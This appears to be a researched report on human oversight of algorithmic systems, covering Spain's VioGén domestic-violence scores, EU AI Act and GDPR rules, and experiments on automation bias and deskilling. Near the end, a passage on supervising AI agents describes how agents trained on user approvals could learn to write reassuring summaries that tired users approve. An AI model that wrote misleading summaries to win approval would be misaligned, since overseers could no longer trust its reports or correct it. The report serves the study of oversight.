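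More importantly, Eticas says the developers wanted cut-offs that put few dangerous cases in the lowest group and most serious ones at medium risk or above, but also kept the groups in proportion to the resources available for protection. A "low risk" rating therefore partly means that other women have a stronger claim on a limited number of officers.

The ministry states that the cut-offs don't change while the system is in use, and the number of women at medium risk or above rose from about 3,000 in 2015 to almost 9,000 in 2021. Eticas therefore goes too far when it says that the system gives only as many extreme scores as the police have the resources for.

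### What women with low scores are owed

Some victims' organisations think a low score makes no sense for a woman who has just gone to the police, because her abuser may treat her report as a challenge, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. They have a point about the danger, but if police gave every woman the highest score, they would still have to decide whose homes to patrol, with less information to guide them.

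In the example above, suppose intensive protection halves the risk of death. Giving it to the 10,000 women in the high group would save six lives, while giving it to 10,000 women in the low group would save one, so police are right to put the high group first. But a lighter measure given to the whole low group would also save six lives if it prevented a third of the deaths there. Since that group is nine times as large, the lighter measure would be equally good value if it cost a ninth as much per woman. One such measure might be a quick response, like the one Hemid needed, whenever a man breaches a restraining order.

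The state also owes these women more than it owes the general public, because it encourages them to report, which may put them in greater danger. A woman who believes the police are protecting her may also decide not to move in with relatives. If the police then do nothing, they can't claim that only the husband did harm.

A woman should at least know what her risk level means, since she probably wouldn't take "low" to mean a one-in-seven chance of further harm. The ministry's figures show that about 8 per cent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 per cent of those rated at low risk reported further harm.

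Women also need a way to correct a wrong score without having to find a specialist lawyer. A woman from southern Spain whom the New York Times calls Luz repeatedly received low scores because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell police everything. Her score rose to extreme only after she worked with a lawyer who specialised in such cases, and police then protected her around the clock.

VioGén can't help women who never contact the police, and about three-quarters of the women killed had no score. That share could grow if women learn from low scores that reporting achieves little.

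### What VioGén 2 changed

The police began using a new platform, VioGén 2, in October 2024, according to the Spanish Ministry of Territorial Policy's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025). The new rules took effect at the end of June 2025. The questionnaires have new indicators, and the ministry has recalibrated the formula. The head of the unit responsible says this reduces the risk of error (Spanish Ministry of Territorial Policy, 2025), but the statement gives no error rates.

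The overhaul removed the lowest level, "not appreciated", leaving low, medium, high and extreme. The ministry acknowledges that the old label didn't fit well with later events, since some women who were given it went on to suffer serious attacks. The new label is more accurate, but it doesn't protect anyone by itself. Shortly before the overhaul, about 85 per cent of more than 100,000 active cases were at the two lowest levels, and most of those women will presumably now be rated low risk.

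If a court grants protection to a woman at low risk, police must reassess her within 15 days of the first assessment. Later reviews must follow within 60 days while court measures are in force, or within 90 days if there are none. Police must also reassess her after a new report or a breach of a court order. Hemid won a restraining order within days of her report, so under these rules police would have had to review her case more than a month before her death. That review might have raised her risk level if police had learned of her husband's threats.

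Several other rules address past failures. Officers must try to check the woman's account against other sources, such as witnesses and relatives, and keep "not known" answers to a minimum. They have up to 72 hours to complete the final version of the first assessment, but must give her a preliminary risk level before she leaves the station. They must also tell her the main reasons for that level and the specific dangers she faces, and record that they have told her all of this.

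Officers can still raise the risk level the system assigns, but not lower it, even though the rules say the officer makes the final decision, "in agreement or disagreement" with the system. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of the new formula. To run one, researchers would need the scores and later outcomes of women at every risk level, including those whose cases police have closed.

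## The European Union's duty of human oversight

Spain relies on police officers to notice when a woman's risk score is too low. The European Union (EU) will soon require people to keep a similar watch on many other systems. Its AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and classes others as high-risk. It sets rules for the companies that make high-risk systems, called providers, and the organisations that use them, called deployers. One of these rules requires that people be able to oversee the system.

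### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the act puts the first duty on the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

1. understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
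2. remain aware that they may rely on its output too much (automation bias);
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

When software ranks emergency department patients by urgency, the nurse in charge should know whether it tends to underrate people who can't describe their pain, and whether a score of 7 is a probability or just a place in the queue. She must be able to move a man with chest pain to the front. If the software starts ranking everyone as urgent, she must be able to switch it off and run the queue without it.

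This gives the nurse much of the power and knowledge that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. It does less about automation bias, because a person can know about a bias and still have it. Article 14 also contains no test of how many errors overseers catch.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers such as hospitals and police forces to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Support could include enough time, but the article doesn't mention time or performance targets like naviHealth's, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

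Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months, which is a short time when harm is slow to come to light. Angela Lipps left jail almost six months after a judge signed the warrant for her arrest. A police force that kept logs for only the minimum period could have deleted the log of the search that matched her within days of her release, though police must also document such searches in the case file.

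### A second person to check a face match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, usually by their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. However, EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it deems the rule disproportionate. These authorities can detain or deport people, so the exemption applies where a false match can do the most harm. There is a reasonable case for the exemption when a camera flags a violent suspect who may be gone before a second officer can look, but not when detectives have weeks to examine a recorded image.

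The second check may also achieve less than it seems to. According to a recital (an explanatory passage in the act) that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the two people can work for the same organisation, and one of them can be the person operating the system. Even if they do not confer, the same resemblance can mislead both.

Suppose a fifth of false matches are close lookalikes, and a checker accepts 90 per cent of these and 10 per cent of the rest. One checker then accepts 26 per cent of all false matches (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). Two checkers would both accept 17 per cent (0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.1²). If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both accept only about 7 per cent (0.26²), but the close lookalikes usually fool both checkers.

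Article 26 also bars police from making a decision with an adverse legal effect based "solely" on a face search of recorded images. Detroit's settlement is stricter, because it also forbids an arrest based on a match followed directly by a line-up. In that situation, a European police force could argue that it no longer relies solely on the software, because a witness picked the suspect from the line-up.

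Police must also get authorisation for such a search from a judge or similar authority, within 48 hours at the latest. They don't need it when they first identify a potential suspect from verifiable facts linked to the offence, and this exemption seems to cover the search that led to Lipps. Police will have to report their use of these searches to regulators every year. If regulators publish the totals, Europeans may learn how many searches police run for each wrongful arrest, which nobody knows for the United States.

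### Which systems count as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as policing and access to essential services. As *High-risk AI systems* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, explains, the act also covers AI in products that already need outside assessment under EU safety law, including many medical devices. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* gives examples for policing, and the Commission has a companion page on essential services.

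| System | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Software that ranks emergency calls or emergency patients | High-risk |
| Software with which a local authority allocates home-care hours | High-risk |
| Software that sets health insurance premiums | High-risk |
| Software that decides health insurance claims | Outside the insurance category |
| Medical devices that need outside assessment | High-risk |
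| Police face searches of recorded images | High-risk |
| Live police face scanning in public places | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
| Police scores for reoffending or domestic violence | High-risk |
| Cameras that look for weapons | Outside the policing category |
| Software that manages road traffic | High-risk |
| Driving software in cars | Mostly left to vehicle law |

The insurance category is oddly narrow. It covers only software that sets premiums, though a patient in a nursing facility may lose far more from a refused claim than from a higher premium. A tool like nH Predict might still count as high-risk if an insurer used it to administer a public benefit for the state. Software like the program that mistook Taki Allen's crisps for a gun falls outside the policing category because it detects objects and doesn't assess people.

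The Commission calls domestic violence scores a "classic example" of a system that assesses a person's risk of becoming a victim. Whether the act covers VioGén is less certain, because it applies only to software that infers how to produce its output, and lawyers could dispute whether a formula that adds fixed weights does that. If VioGén is covered, the officer's final say won't exempt it, because the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*.

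Cars are the largest gap. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* notes that the draft guidelines count lane-assistance systems as safety components. That classification does not make Article 14 apply to cars. Under the 2024 text, the Commission only has to take the act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle-approval rules. National laws can add their own form of oversight, as Britain's does outside the EU. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a human "technical supervisor" who can approve a manoeuvre or deactivate the car remotely. The supervisor does not have to watch the road all the time, so the role is closer to that of Waymo's remote helpers than to Vasquez's.

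### Later dates and missing guidance

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules. The rules for Annex III, including law enforcement, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. The new dates apply even if the other standards are still unfinished.

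Some systems will have longer to comply. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the act covers a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must eventually comply even without such a change, but the 2024 text gave them until August 2030. A police force that buys a face-search system in 2027 may therefore have years before Article 14 affects it.

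The Commission does not appear to have issued guidance on how to carry out oversight. Its 167-page *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, cover only which systems are high-risk, and guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers are to follow, according to Hogan Lovells. A hospital preparing for 2027 can read the EDPS's advice on oversight, but it has no official answer on how many cases one nurse can properly supervise.

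### When a score is itself the decision

An older law already restricts automated decisions, whether or not the software counts as AI. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies when a decision about an individual rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Such decisions are lawful only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

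An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate a score and another act on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender turned down a loan applicant known as OQ, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

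The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling. It held that an agency's score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to start, carry out or end a contract, in the wording Michalsons gives. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the court relied on the German court's account that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Without this reading, applicants could have been stuck between a bank that couldn't explain the score and an agency that denied having decided anything.

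The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, so the prohibition applies even if nobody invokes it. But the ruling didn't ban credit scores. The case went back to the German court to decide whether a national exemption allowed them.

The ruling comes close to treating quasi-automation, in which a human merely signs off, as full automation. But the court set no numerical threshold for how heavily someone must rely on a score. So a bank could have its staff overturn a few scores each month to make its reliance look weaker, without reading the other applications any more carefully.

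### The SCHUFA test in policing

The SCHUFA ruling doesn't bind police directly, because a separate directive from 2016 governs most of their use of personal data. Article 11 of that directive similarly restricts solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, so a court could extend the reasoning in SCHUFA to the police.

Whether a face match determines what police do depends on which decision is examined. In London, fewer than half of the live alerts led to an arrest, so the software evidently didn't determine whom police arrested. But if officers stop nearly everyone the cameras flag, the alert does determine whom they stop. For searches of recorded images, the question would be how often a match leads to a warrant without independent evidence. The court in SCHUFA relied on how the bank normally behaved, so one case like Lipps's isn't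 enough to establish this.

VioGén is a stronger candidate. Officers reportedly keep its risk level in 95 per cent of cases. Women at the two lowest levels made up 87 per cent of active cases in 2021. Even if officers had used every change to raise one of these women's levels, they would have raised about 6 per cent of low scores (5 ÷ 87) and kept the other 94 per cent, which is close to "almost all cases".

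Spain could reply that officers reach the same view independently. This would be relevant because the test is whether officers rely on the score, and the 95 per cent figure shows only that they agree with it. If a court did treat the score as the decision, Spain would need a law that authorises such decisions and gives the woman a right to human intervention. An officer who merely accepts the score would hardly satisfy that right.

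### The right to an explanation

Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask a deployer to explain the main elements of a decision and the AI system's role in it. The decision must be based on the output of an Annex III system, have legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the right in Article 22, this one applies even when a human made the decision. A woman whom police sent home because of a low score could use it if the scoring system counts as AI and no national exception for policing applies.

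A patient harmed by diagnostic software may not have the AI Act's right to an explanation, because it doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only as medical devices. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* points out that it also excludes safety components in road traffic management. AlgoSoc argues that the right may have limited practical effect alongside the similar right in the GDPR. In 2025 the Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR right broadly, requiring companies to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied to a person's data.

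An explanation helps only if it gives the person something to challenge. A woman who is told "The system rated your risk as low and the officer agreed" learns what role the software played, but not that the officer failed to record her husband's threats.

### Green's objection to oversight laws

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people can't provide the oversight they require. Studies had found that people often fail to recognise when an algorithm is wrong and sometimes overrule it when it is right. The next section examines such experiments.

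Green argues that these policies make matters worse in two ways. They make flawed systems look acceptable, because an agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by promising that an official will check it. They also shift blame from the people who chose the algorithm to the official who failed to correct it, much as blame for the Tempe crash fell on Vasquez. Green wrote before the EU finalised the AI Act, but Article 14 depends on much the same assumption about overseers.

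Under his alternative, a government agency would have to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the form of oversight it proposes. The agency would then have to open its case to public review and could go ahead only with democratic approval. Spain's interior ministry, for instance, would have had to test whether officers raise the right women's scores before it relied on them to do so.

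Article 14 is only one of the AI Act's safeguards. Providers must also manage risks, check their data and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and human oversight is meant especially for the risks that remain. This weakens the charge that the act uses human overseers to excuse bad systems. But for most Annex III uses, providers assess their own compliance, so they face a lighter burden of proof than Green wants.

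Article 27 of the act does require public bodies and some private deployers, before they adopt a system, to assess its effect on fundamental rights and describe how people will oversee it. The European Commission has consulted on a template for this assessment (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). However, describing oversight is much easier than showing that it works, and the deployer must notify a regulator of the result but does not need its approval.

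Another reply is that oversight can improve. In a 2023 article on the AI Act, Johann Laux accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. He proposes to organise oversight so that it doesn't depend on trusting any one overseer, for example through collective decisions, limited terms and review by courts. These safeguards make sense for a benefits office but would do little for a decision that someone has to make in seconds. Their effect on error rates would also need testing, which is roughly what Green asks for.

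The most serious problem with Green's burden of proof is that it favours an institution's current practice, which may also be untested. If a hospital's nurses miss more emergencies than a new triage program would, patients are harmed while the hospital gathers evidence. The rule would have to allow trials in which people still check every case, as in the first phase of Utah's pilots, and compare the program with current practice rather than perfection. Public approval also doesn't guarantee that a policing tool is fair if its errors fall mainly on a minority.

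### Whether people should have a right to a human decision

Article 14 imposes duties on providers and deployers, but it doesn't entitle the person affected to have a human decide her case. Some philosophers and lawyers think she should have that right even if the machine makes fewer mistakes.

Reuben Binns, in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), bases part of the argument for human oversight on individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits. An algorithm gives the same result for people with the same recorded features. Suppose software predicts that a woman with a broken hip can go home after 20 days, but she lives alone at the top of four flights of stairs. If the software has no field for stairs, they can't affect its prediction. Its designers can add one, but the next patient may have a different problem that nobody thought of. A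 person can recognise that a new fact matters without having seen a similar case.

This argument also counts against having a person review only the cases where the software reports low confidence. The software may report very high confidence in the case of the woman with the broken hip because it has no information about the stairs.

Dignity is another argument for human oversight. Someone who may lose her liberty or her treatment should be able to explain herself to a person who understands what that loss means. People also want someone to answer for the decision, and nobody can cross-examine or discipline a program. Both are reasons to give people a real hearing. Although a doctor signed Cigna's batch refusals, patients got neither a chance to explain themselves nor someone to answer for the decision.

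In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq rejects such a right. He replies that human officials also judge people by stereotypes, and that their stated reasons may not be their real ones. He adds that a machine's designers and users can answer for it in court. He proposes instead a right to a "better decision", meaning a well-calibrated machine decision that also respects fair procedure, privacy and equality.

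In statistics, a score is calibrated if a share *p* of the people given a probability *p* of some outcome go on to experience it. If 3 in 10,000 women who report violence are later killed, a program that gave every woman a risk of 0.03 per cent would be calibrated but useless for deciding whom to protect. Huq's broader standard would therefore have to require that the system also distinguish between people at different risk.

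The right would also be hard to use. A person can't tell from their own case whether a score is calibrated, because that depends on what happened to thousands of others. In practice, a regulator would have to test the system on their behalf. Huq's position is therefore close to Green's, except that Green would require the evidence before anyone adopts the system. For routine decisions with measurable outcomes, such testing probably protects more people than having a human sign off on each decision.

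But testing the whole system doesn't help a person whose case is the exception. That person needs someone who is required to consider facts the system didn't use, has the authority to act on them, and does so before the harm is permanent. A right to this kind of review is narrower than a right to have a human decide everything, and easier to defend. For Lipps, it would have meant that someone looked at her bank records in July instead of December.

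## Experiments on whether human overseers catch errors

Article 14 relies on competent, well-supported people to notice when a system is wrong, and Green doubts that they will. Experiments can test this because researchers know which outputs are wrong, whereas hospitals and police forces usually don't.

### Biased advice on hiring and lending

In one of the largest experiments, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played a game that showed how much of a loan they would pay back. The professionals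 earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received them from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told both AI groups which kind they had, and warned the generic AI's group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

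Oversight did not prevent discrimination. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women, while those advised by the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, so the warning seems to have had little effect. This is a problem for Article 14, which relies partly on overseers knowing a system's limits.

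Oversight may still have reduced the discrimination. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, so the generic AI would presumably have rejected more women if it had decided alone. But the professionals ignored fair advice as often as unfair advice, and most of them would have earned more by always following either AI.

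Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. They also conclude that professionals overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, but those preferences affected choices no more with an AI than without one.

The experiment can't show what trained staff would do over months in a real job. The stakes were a few euros, and participants never learned how their choices turned out. In later interviews, 13 participants asked for such feedback and for guidance on when to override the AI. They also tended to put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, so better information alone might not have changed their choices. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

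### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average results divided by the spread of individual results.

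On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI alone was better, adding a person made the result worse than using the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

One team used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI.

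Suppose a machine makes yes-or-no decisions and is right with probability *a*. An overseer reverses its wrong decisions with probability *c* and its right ones with probability *o*. The final accuracy is *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*, which is higher than *a* only if *c*/*o* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). If the machine is right 73 per cent of the time, the overseer must be more than 2.7 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. That ratio must exceed 19 if the machine is right 95 per cent of the time, and 99 if it is right 99 per cent of the time. If machines improve but the overseer gets no better at telling wrong decisions from right ones, her reversals will eventually lower average accuracy.

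But average accuracy is the wrong measure if some errors are much worse than others. A doctor who holds back five safe renewals of a blood thinner for every dangerous one she stops makes the service less accurate, yet she may save lives. If letting a wrong decision through is *k* times as bad as reversing a right one, she does more good than harm as long as she reverses fewer than *k* right decisions for every wrong one she stops. The meta-analysis doesn't weight errors by how much harm they do, so it doesn't show whether oversight is worthwhile when one kind of error can be fatal.

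The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the combination of staff and AI, because the researchers could pick the better of the two after seeing the results, while an organisation often doesn't know beforehand which will do better. If the two are about equally good, the higher measured score will be partly luck, so the combination is held to too high a standard. The experiments cover the tasks that researchers chose to study rather than a representative sample of workplaces.

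Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI. People again did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but the combination again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents searched the literature and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain.

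In this newer set, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation across very different studies, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments with a fixed division of labour, too few to tell whether dividing the work helps.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

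Most of these experiments measure overall performance, but a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether doctors catch errors. The researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and gave each six fictional cases to diagnose with optional help from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received correct advice. The others received advice with deliberate, serious errors in three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of the doctors consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

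Doctors given correct advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected scores only on the three cases where the advice was flawed, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. The course on AI evidently didn't protect the doctors, but there was no untrained group to show whether it helped.

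The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so it shows that doctors did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but not that they would have done better with no advice. It was small, and the AI made serious errors in half the cases, a rate no hospital would accept.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues compared how radiologists performed with right and wrong advice on the same kind of task. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

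| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did considerably better, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group gave the wrong grade more than half the time. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the results don't measure how often radiologists would miss a real product's errors, which may be rarer and either easier or harder to spot.

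In a simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy well below what they achieved without AI, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. The review also says that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable. The figure presumably refers to the odds, since a probability that starts above 10 per cent can't rise tenfold.

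### Whether overseers lose their skill

Overseers may lose the ability to catch a machine's errors if they stop doing the work themselves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this loss of skill at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and they used it only on some days.

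The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Omer Ahmad of University College London called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, Scimex reports.

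The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but a larger share were men, which makes them more likely. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. A heavier workload is harder to rule out. There were 795 eligible examinations before AI was introduced and 1,382 afterwards, including those done without AI but excluding the first 100 at each clinic after the change, so the doctors may have been busier and more tired.

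Detection with AI switched on was 25.3 per cent, also lower than before the clinics had AI. If the doctors' dependence on AI explained the whole drop, detection should have recovered when the AI was on, so part of the drop probably has another cause. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may have missed mainly less dangerous growths, although the study was too small to be sure.

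Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 per cent of patients before AI use, 39.5 per cent during it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. The six experienced doctors stayed at about 27 to 28 per cent in all three phases. Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the phases before and after AI use.

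The Norwegian study followed the same doctors over time, but it doesn't disprove the Polish result. It used a different AI system and counted polyps instead of confirmed adenomas. Norwegian doctors also knew the AI was gone in the last phase, whereas Polish doctors still had it on other days and may have relaxed without it. Some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. Together, the studies make it reasonable to worry that working with AI erodes doctors' skills, but they don't establish that it does.

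### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, Kristina Lång of Lund University and colleagues randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to this standard method or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

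| | Screening with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, with almost the same rate of false alarms (1.5 against 1.4 per cent). But screening can also find slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed the woman, so finding more is not necessarily a benefit. The final results, which The Lancet published in January 2026, therefore concern interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one. Many of these are cancers that the radiologists missed or that grew quickly.

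There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard reading. That is 12 per cent fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. By the trial's own test, the AI method was no worse on this measure, but the trial did not show that it was better. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but left only 11 fewer interval cancers. Standard screening may find some of the remaining 65 at a later round, and others may never have caused harm. The trial has not shown whether fewer women die with AI screening.

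The AI identified where a second reader would be most useful, rather than giving radiologists a verdict to approve. A radiologist still read every mammogram and decided whether to call the woman back, unlike in designs where confident outputs take effect unchecked. If the AI gave a low score to a cancer it couldn't recognise, one radiologist could still find it.

Automation bias was still possible, because radiologists could see the score and may have looked less carefully at a mammogram with a low score, such as 2. The interval cancer results are reassuring, since cancers missed this way would tend to show up as interval cancers. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images, and the trial tested scoring and marking together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from directing the second reader. The trial used one AI system in one part of Sweden, with fairly experienced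 radiologists.

Other services could direct their reviewers in a similar way. Utah's doctors could check every blood thinner renewal and a sample of the rest, instead of only a random sample of all renewals. This works only if the risk ranking is good and the decision can wait for a review.

### People who supervise agents

An AI agent is harder to check than a mammogram because it may take dozens of steps before it produces a result. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires, because users who have to approve one action after another stop reading the requests and gradually lose the skill to judge them. The researchers update Bainbridge's argument about automated plants, and add that developers may make the problem worse by training agents on users' approvals, since an agent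 can learn to write reassuring summaries if tired users approve whatever looks fluent.

This paper, from August 2026, argues a position and contains no experiment. It cites a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The study is direct evidence of shortcuts, but the evidence for lasting loss of skill comes mostly from people who used AI for other work, and the Norwegian study suggests that such loss is not inevitable.

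Evidence from real use is more mixed. In February 2026 Anthropic published figures on Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to rely less on reviewing actions beforehand and more on being able to intervene. The figures come from the company that sells the agent, and they can't show whether users interrupted at the right moments or how many harmful actions they missed.

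### What helps people catch errors

In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to make easy, low-stakes choices about food with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who saw it immediately with an explanation.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors written cases to test whether they should see an AI's view before or after giving their own. Doctors scored 75 per cent with ordinary reference sources, 82 per cent when they gave their own view first, and 85 per cent when they saw the AI's first. The difference between the two AI groups could easily be chance, but doctors who saw the AI's view first did significantly better on the final diagnosis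 and next steps, by 8.9 points.

These results are compatible with Buçinca's, because the researchers planted no errors and the AI alone scored about 87 per cent, so being drawn towards its answer usually helped. Judging first is most useful when the machine may be wrong, which is when oversight matters. Everett and colleagues also found that the AI's answers tended to follow the doctors'. When the doctor went first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of sampled cases, against 3 per cent when the AI went first. An organisation that wants two independent opinions should therefore also keep the doctor's answer from the machine.

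The Qazi group's later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), gave 72 doctors six cases, three of them with planted errors in ChatGPT's advice. One group saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each piece of advice. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The evidence is promising but comes from one small trial. Three other AI models produced the rating, so it may miss an error that they share with ChatGPT. Doctors could also come to trust a green light as uncritically as they trusted the advice.

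It is unclear how much extra time helps once a reviewer has enough to read the case. Buçinca's experiment included a delay, but none of the medical trials described here compared reviewers who had different amounts of time. A minimum review time is therefore easier to justify as a way to stop reviewers from approving cases without reading them than as a way to catch subtle errors.

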